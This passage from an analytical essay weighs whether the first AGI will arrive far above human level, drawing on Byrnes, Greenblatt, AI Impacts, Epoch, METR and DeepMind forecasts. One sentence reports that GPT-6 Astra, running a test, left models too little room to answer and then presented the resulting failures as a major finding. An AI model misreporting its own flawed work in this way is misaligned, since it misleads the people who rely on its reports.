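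- A system that doesn't imitate people gets no human-level understanding for free. It has to climb there by itself, as AlphaZero did, and anything that could block it above human level would probably have blocked it lower down.
- Language models set a high bar. Few people will notice or pay for a new approach until it does something that language models can't, and by then most of the hard research will be over.

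In calendar time, Byrnes puts the gap between "seemingly irrelevant" and superintelligence at zero to two years. If the gap is two years, there may well be a human-level AGI for some months, followed by fast growth. If it is close to zero, one training run could pass both thresholds within about a week, and the first AGI would start high in the full sense. Byrnes does not rule that out. He does not need an intelligence explosion for either outcome, because he thinks the hard part is over before AI is good enough to improve itself.

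The new system would start high in its ability to learn. Byrnes says it might know nothing about cryptocurrency when somebody first asks, but after a day of reading and experimenting, which at its speed is equivalent to months or years of study, it would understand the subject better than any expert.

One objection is that if such a powerful approach existed, someone would have found it already. Byrnes concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. His exceptions are wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The wheels and the bat show that people can overlook a simple idea for decades, but neither changed much outside its own niche. Chain reactions are the most relevant of the four, because physicists had to understand the nucleus before they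 could produce one. Byrnes suggests that AI researchers may still be missing a comparable piece of understanding.

He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers with a million-dollar prize for a proof. He argued that a problem can resist great effort for a long time and still have an elegant solution.

In February 2026 Byrnes told Liron, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that language models struggle more the further they get from what humans have explored or written about. Liron objected that they could already program almost anything. Byrnes answered that there is so much code online that a new programming task can closely resemble something in the training data. His standard for AGI is an AI that founds a company and grows it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.

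Byrnes also softened his position in that interview. He used to say that language models would plateau, but he told Liron that this was never the right word, because chess engines haven't plateaued either and they still only play chess. When Liron pressed him, he supposed he would have been surprised at how much the models could do. He still expects that they will always be weaker than the human brain in some respects and that a new approach will replace them.

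### Greenblatt's case for a slower arrival

Greenblatt's reply doesn't depend on language models reaching AGI. Even if Byrnes is right about a new approach, Greenblatt expects an inefficient version to come first and people to compensate with more hardware, which is the workaround in the ten-part model. He expects somebody to use a far bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, because going from an algorithm a thousand times less efficient than the brain to one that equals it would take time.

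He also doubts that AlphaZero's improvement took as little computing power as Byrnes suggests. He estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power raised that kind of program by 2–4 standard deviations on the scale of human Go players. Going from a skilled player to far beyond the world's best means rising about 5.5 standard deviations, which he estimates takes 30 to 300 times more computing power. For AI in general, he expects a tenfold increase to add only about 1.2 standard deviations around the level of top humans. If that rate held for the whole 5.5, the improvement would require nearly 40,000 times more computing power.

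How much this slows things down depends on how much computing power the first skilled version uses. If it already fills the largest data centre in the world, even a 30-fold increase would take years of construction. If it runs on one gaming card, its developers could get a 40,000-fold increase by renting a large data centre. The disagreement about sudden arrival is therefore partly about how much computing power the first working version will need. Byrnes's low figure is a guess from neuroscience that he does not defend in the post.

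The two also disagree about mixing the new approach with the old one. Greenblatt thinks developers could add imitation of human data to almost any learning method, and would do so because it brings useful results sooner. Byrnes answers with the example of Alice, who says "huh?" when she hears a remark she doesn't understand. He argues that she would probably learn less if a module in her brain made her repeat such remarks. Greenblatt replies that the brain's own algorithm need not be able to use imitation, as long as developers can find some way to combine the two.

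Another commenter bases an argument on evolution, which works in small steps that each have to be useful. If the brain depends on, say, 20 innovations, each must have helped when it appeared, so a system with only some of them should be useful too. It might be an AGI that is extremely expensive to run, or one about as capable as an unskilled worker. A different commenter points out that engineers may not follow evolution's order. Inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in.

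Byrnes accepts that brain-like AGI will work badly before it works well, but he says the bad versions will not impress anyone, because they will do nothing that language models cannot. He also challenges gradualists to name a bottleneck that would let the new approach look promising while keeping it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one. Greenblatt suggests the slow improvement of algorithms. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes responds that the steady gains in language models, to the extent they are real, come from the models' heavy reliance on data and computing power, which brain-like AGI would not share.

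The comparison with language models also weakens his argument. As language models improve, a rival approach has to be more capable before anyone notices it, so it is more likely to start at a high level, but its lead over existing AI will be smaller. If language models can already do most intellectual work when the new approach overtakes them, its arrival will be a smaller jump on any broader metric. If they can already do virtually all of it, they will have been the first AGI, and the new approach will be part of takeoff.

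### Continual learning as a test case

Continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends, is a plausible missing ingredient. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed it in 2025 as the main thing that AI lacked. A language model normally stops changing when its developers finish training it, so it doesn't get better at a job with practice the way a new employee does. The future AI that Byrnes envisions would learn continuously. He warns that this would make safety tests less informative, because a system that fails to understand something during a test might work it out later.

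A model can partly compensate by writing notes for itself, searching old files and rereading whatever it needs. Liron, a software engineer, gives an example from early 2026. When he wants to change a program he wrote a year earlier, he asks a coding agent that has never seen it to make the change. The agent spends about thirty seconds reading the code and finishes sooner than he could relearn how the program works. It reads so fast that it hardly matters that it has learned nothing lasting about the program.

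In the ten-part model, continual learning is a weak part that workarounds have already raised well above 0.01, at least for programming. Proper continual learning would then be a valuable improvement to systems already in wide use, and developers could add it in stages, for instance by retraining a model on its recent work every month, then every day.

Programming is a favourable case, though, because nearly everything an engineer needs to know about a program is in its files. Much of what an experienced manager or nurse knows is not written down, so rereading is a poor substitute for having learned it. If continual learning does produce a jump, it is more likely in jobs like these.

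## Whether a system that matches humans at everything must already exceed them

If learning on the job is what machines do worst, they will reach human level at it last, after years of improving at everything else. AI Impacts calls the general version of this the "uneven skills" argument. To replace a person, a machine needs a minimal level of every ability the work requires. Machine abilities improve at different rates, so by the time the weakest is good enough, most of the others will be well past human level. The first complete AGI would then be superhuman in most respects, even though no single ability had improved suddenly.

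Suppose an AGI needs ten abilities and machines reach human level at one more each year. When they reach human level at the tenth, they have been ahead of people at the other nine for one to nine years. Their average lead across all ten is 4.5 years of progress when AGI arrives, even though all ten trends are smooth.

Uneven skills are the most plausible of the three routes because they require only that machines and people are good at different things, while spare hardware and a missing ingredient both require something unusual to happen. But this route would put the first AGI less far above human level. A system whose weakest ability has only just reached human level is not a superintelligence, and if that ability is judging which problems are worth solving, its other strengths may be hard to use.

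### Partial systems as tools

AI Impacts illustrates the argument with self-driving cars. A car has to be safe in all circumstances before anyone lets it drive alone, and by then it may be much better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety might therefore improve abruptly when such cars become common. Similarly, the first AI that could automate a wide range of tasks as well as people might do them much better in some respects, and performance in those respects would improve abruptly.

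AI Impacts replies that uneven skills can't often cause large jumps, because the same reasoning would apply whenever one kind of process replaces another, and such replacements are common while large jumps are rare. The argument also depends on the machine replacing the human all at once, but people usually start using a partial system as a tool long before that. Drivers already navigate by computer, so self-driving cars will bring no jump in navigation. Similarly, a bicycle detector could warn a human driver years before the car could drive itself.

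AI Impacts makes one exception, for speed. If a computer operates very fast but cannot drive safely, a human who still has to steer cannot drive at the computer's speed.

This exception may matter more for AGI than for cars. Suppose a project takes a person 100 hours, and machines learn to do 90 hours' worth of it a hundred times faster. The project now takes about 11 hours, 10 of which are human work. Once machines can do the rest at the same speed, it takes one hour. Automating the last tenth of the work therefore speeds up the project about elevenfold, more than the ninefold speedup from automating the first nine tenths. If machines take over the last ten hours gradually, the gain is less abrupt, but most of it still comes near the end.

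Several other machine strengths resemble speed. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists advantages of digital intelligence that grow with computing power. They include taking in several books within seconds, thinking faster, making exact copies, and passing on what one copy has learned to all the others. People can already get some of these advantages from AI tools, for example by having a chatbot read a book for them. Fast thinking and copying are harder to gain this way as long as a person has to check each step.

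AI Impacts said it would take the uneven-skills argument more seriously if there were more reasons to expect the effect from AGI in particular, especially if tools that complement people did little to reduce it. Speed is plausibly one such reason, although it does not improve the quality of the work.

### The width of the human range

A machine's value could also jump while its abilities rise smoothly. AI Impacts gives the example of boats, which may improve gradually but at some point can reach the next island. In a world that humans dominate, going from slightly worse than people to slightly better could be a similar threshold. This threshold would be specific to AGI, because technology rarely overtakes anything as important and widespread as people.

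AI Impacts argues that there is no single human level to overtake. People vary in skill, and even compared with one person, a machine would be better at some tasks and worse at others. A threshold would require some further condition, such as an employer having to hire either the person or the machine. AI Impacts would reconsider if the human range proved very narrow in some ability that matters for almost every task.

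Yudkowsky has defended a similar view, in which the distance from the "village idiot" to Einstein is tiny on the full scale of possible intelligence. If he is right, even steady progress will cross the human range quickly, and developers might skip it altogether. For example, if progress takes six months to cross the range and a new model appears once a year, the chance that any model lands inside it is one in two.

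AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* presents evidence that the range is wide. A 1957 study by William Shockley found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. AI Impacts cautions that such gaps may be due as much to learning or non-cognitive skills as to general ability.

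A more direct way to measure the range is to see how long AI took to cross it:

| Task | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human, 2006 | About 49 years |
| English draughts | Beginner, around 1956 | Close to the best human, 1994 | About 38 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Above the best human, 2017 | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 21 years |
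| ImageNet, a test of image recognition | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

Some of these endpoints are approximate. The draughts program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because of illness, according to *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020). *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on two results from 2017. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in May, and a version from October beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) notes that DeepMind's StarCraft program compares less well with people if it is not allowed to give commands faster than they can.

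In chess, the AI Impacts figures suggest that the first complete program already played like a beginner, so nearly all the progress up to 2006 took place within the human range, which is the opposite of starting high. Chess also shows how far one ability can exceed the others. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558, compared with a human record of 2882. If the two rating lists are comparable, the standard formula predicts that the best human would score about one point in every fifty games against the program.

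These crossing times are the best evidence that AI will spend a while at human level, but they come mostly from games. The exception is image recognition, which AI Impacts (2020) found took only three years to cross the human range, and which is the only case entirely from the era of large neural networks. A wide range of ability among people also doesn't show that engineers will find the range hard to cross. People may differ mainly in how many harmful mutations they carry. AI Impacts points out that breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but this doesn't show whether the machine was hard or easy to design.

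### The record in late 2026

General-purpose AI models are now uneven in the same way as those game programs. The Riemann hypothesis, Byrnes's example of a problem that resists great effort, was proved with AI assistance in November 2026. Genewein and colleagues mention several other feats, including a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks.

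In the same month, the research group Epoch AI published a test of six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did best, averaging about 82% of that standard, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

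*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a major finding about the models. Judgement was also the weak point when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

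This fits the premise of the uneven-skills argument well. AI is far better than almost everyone at mathematics but still fails at ordinary office research, so an AGI developed from these models will be superhuman at mathematics from the start.

But the record also supports AI Impacts' reply, because people already use these strengths without waiting for AGI. Mathematicians already have the proofs. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect humans to hand over more tasks as AI reaches the full standard on each. Work that meets 65% of the standard still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes, so each task has a threshold, but AI crosses these thresholds at different times.

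AI Impacts' measure can also show whether any recent model was a jump. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported on November 11, 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, compared with a previous record of 169. Epoch had found in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equals about four months of progress. Subtracting the time since the previous record makes the jump even smaller. A ten-year jump would require a gain of 140 points at once.

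A single index can hide uneven abilities. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra's overall score was 166, it scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Equal gains in points also don't have to mean equal gains in usefulness.

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The increase from one hour to 27 took nearly five doublings, spread over twenty months and many models. At the reported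 doubling rate, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in less than two years. This progress is extremely fast, but it involves no sudden jump.

Horizons on real work may be much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, he finds that the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and that the gap is growing. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's rate. If he is right, AI is further from replacing people than benchmarks suggest, so its stronger abilities have more time to pull ahead.

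METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives the range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's guess that AI itself causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027.

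This looks like the early part of an intelligence explosion, and it began before AGI. If progress doubled in speed, a model released a year after the last record would bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate, which AI Impacts' formula would count as a one-year jump. The acceleration is therefore not itself a jump at arrival, but it makes one easier to mistake for fast growth. It also shortens the time AI spends in the human range, making it more likely that a new model will skip the rest of that range.

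The record covers only current methods. It is good evidence about an AGI that developers reach by improving today's models, although smooth progress so far does not rule out a sudden jump at the end. It provides almost no evidence about an AGI built on a different learning algorithm, such as the one Byrnes expects, because that algorithm would not appear in any of these trends until it worked.

### Google DeepMind's view

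Google DeepMind's safety planning relies on this kind of continuity. In its 2025 paper on technical AGI safety, the company assumes that progress will be roughly continuous, with no large jump in general ability unless computing power and research effort also rise sharply. Developers could then learn from problems in weaker systems before they build stronger ones. Under this assumption, AI could still improve very quickly in calendar time if those inputs grow quickly.

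Genewein and colleagues use AGI to mean a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Because current models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, they expect that "the first AGI will already be superhuman on many tasks". They also report that AI algorithms have become more efficient largely through many small changes, with few breakthroughs. In their view, the arrival of AGI may be better described as a series of large changes than as one transformative step.

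They set the bar for superintelligence much higher than the usual definition does. Their example is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and does so at least ten times faster. An AI that performed at expert level on everything would fall between their AGI and their superintelligence. Even an AGI that exceeded the median human at nearly every task could therefore be far from superintelligence in their sense.

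### How the definition of AGI changes the answer

In the example with ten abilities, if AGI must match people at all ten, it arrives 4.5 years past human level on average. If matching people at six is enough, the same technology counts as AGI four years earlier. At that point, machines are up to five years ahead at some abilities and up to four years behind at others, and their average lead is only half a year.

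An AGI that had to match the best human in every field would almost automatically exceed human level, because no person is the best at everything. Under a looser definition, the first AGI could still be worse than people at some work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its co-founder Greg Brockman said that AGI was here, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Astra could not do any of Epoch's tasks to an employee's standard, so if he is right, the first AGI was below human level on those tasks.

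The phrase "human level" also doesn't specify which humans. People with better tools can do more, as Genewein and colleagues point out, so the human level rises as partial AI systems spread. An AGI that is far better at mathematics than an unaided person may be only slightly better than a mathematician who already uses a recent AI model. The mathematician with the model is the fairer comparison for measuring how abruptly AGI would change the world.

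Describing AI as "above" or "below" people also assumes that all minds can be ranked on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* identifies this assumption behind much of the debate. If a system's abilities are very uneven, its rank depends on how much weight each ability gets. A forecaster who cares about scientific discovery might put the first AGI far above human level, while an employer who needs reliable judgement might put the same system barely at that level.
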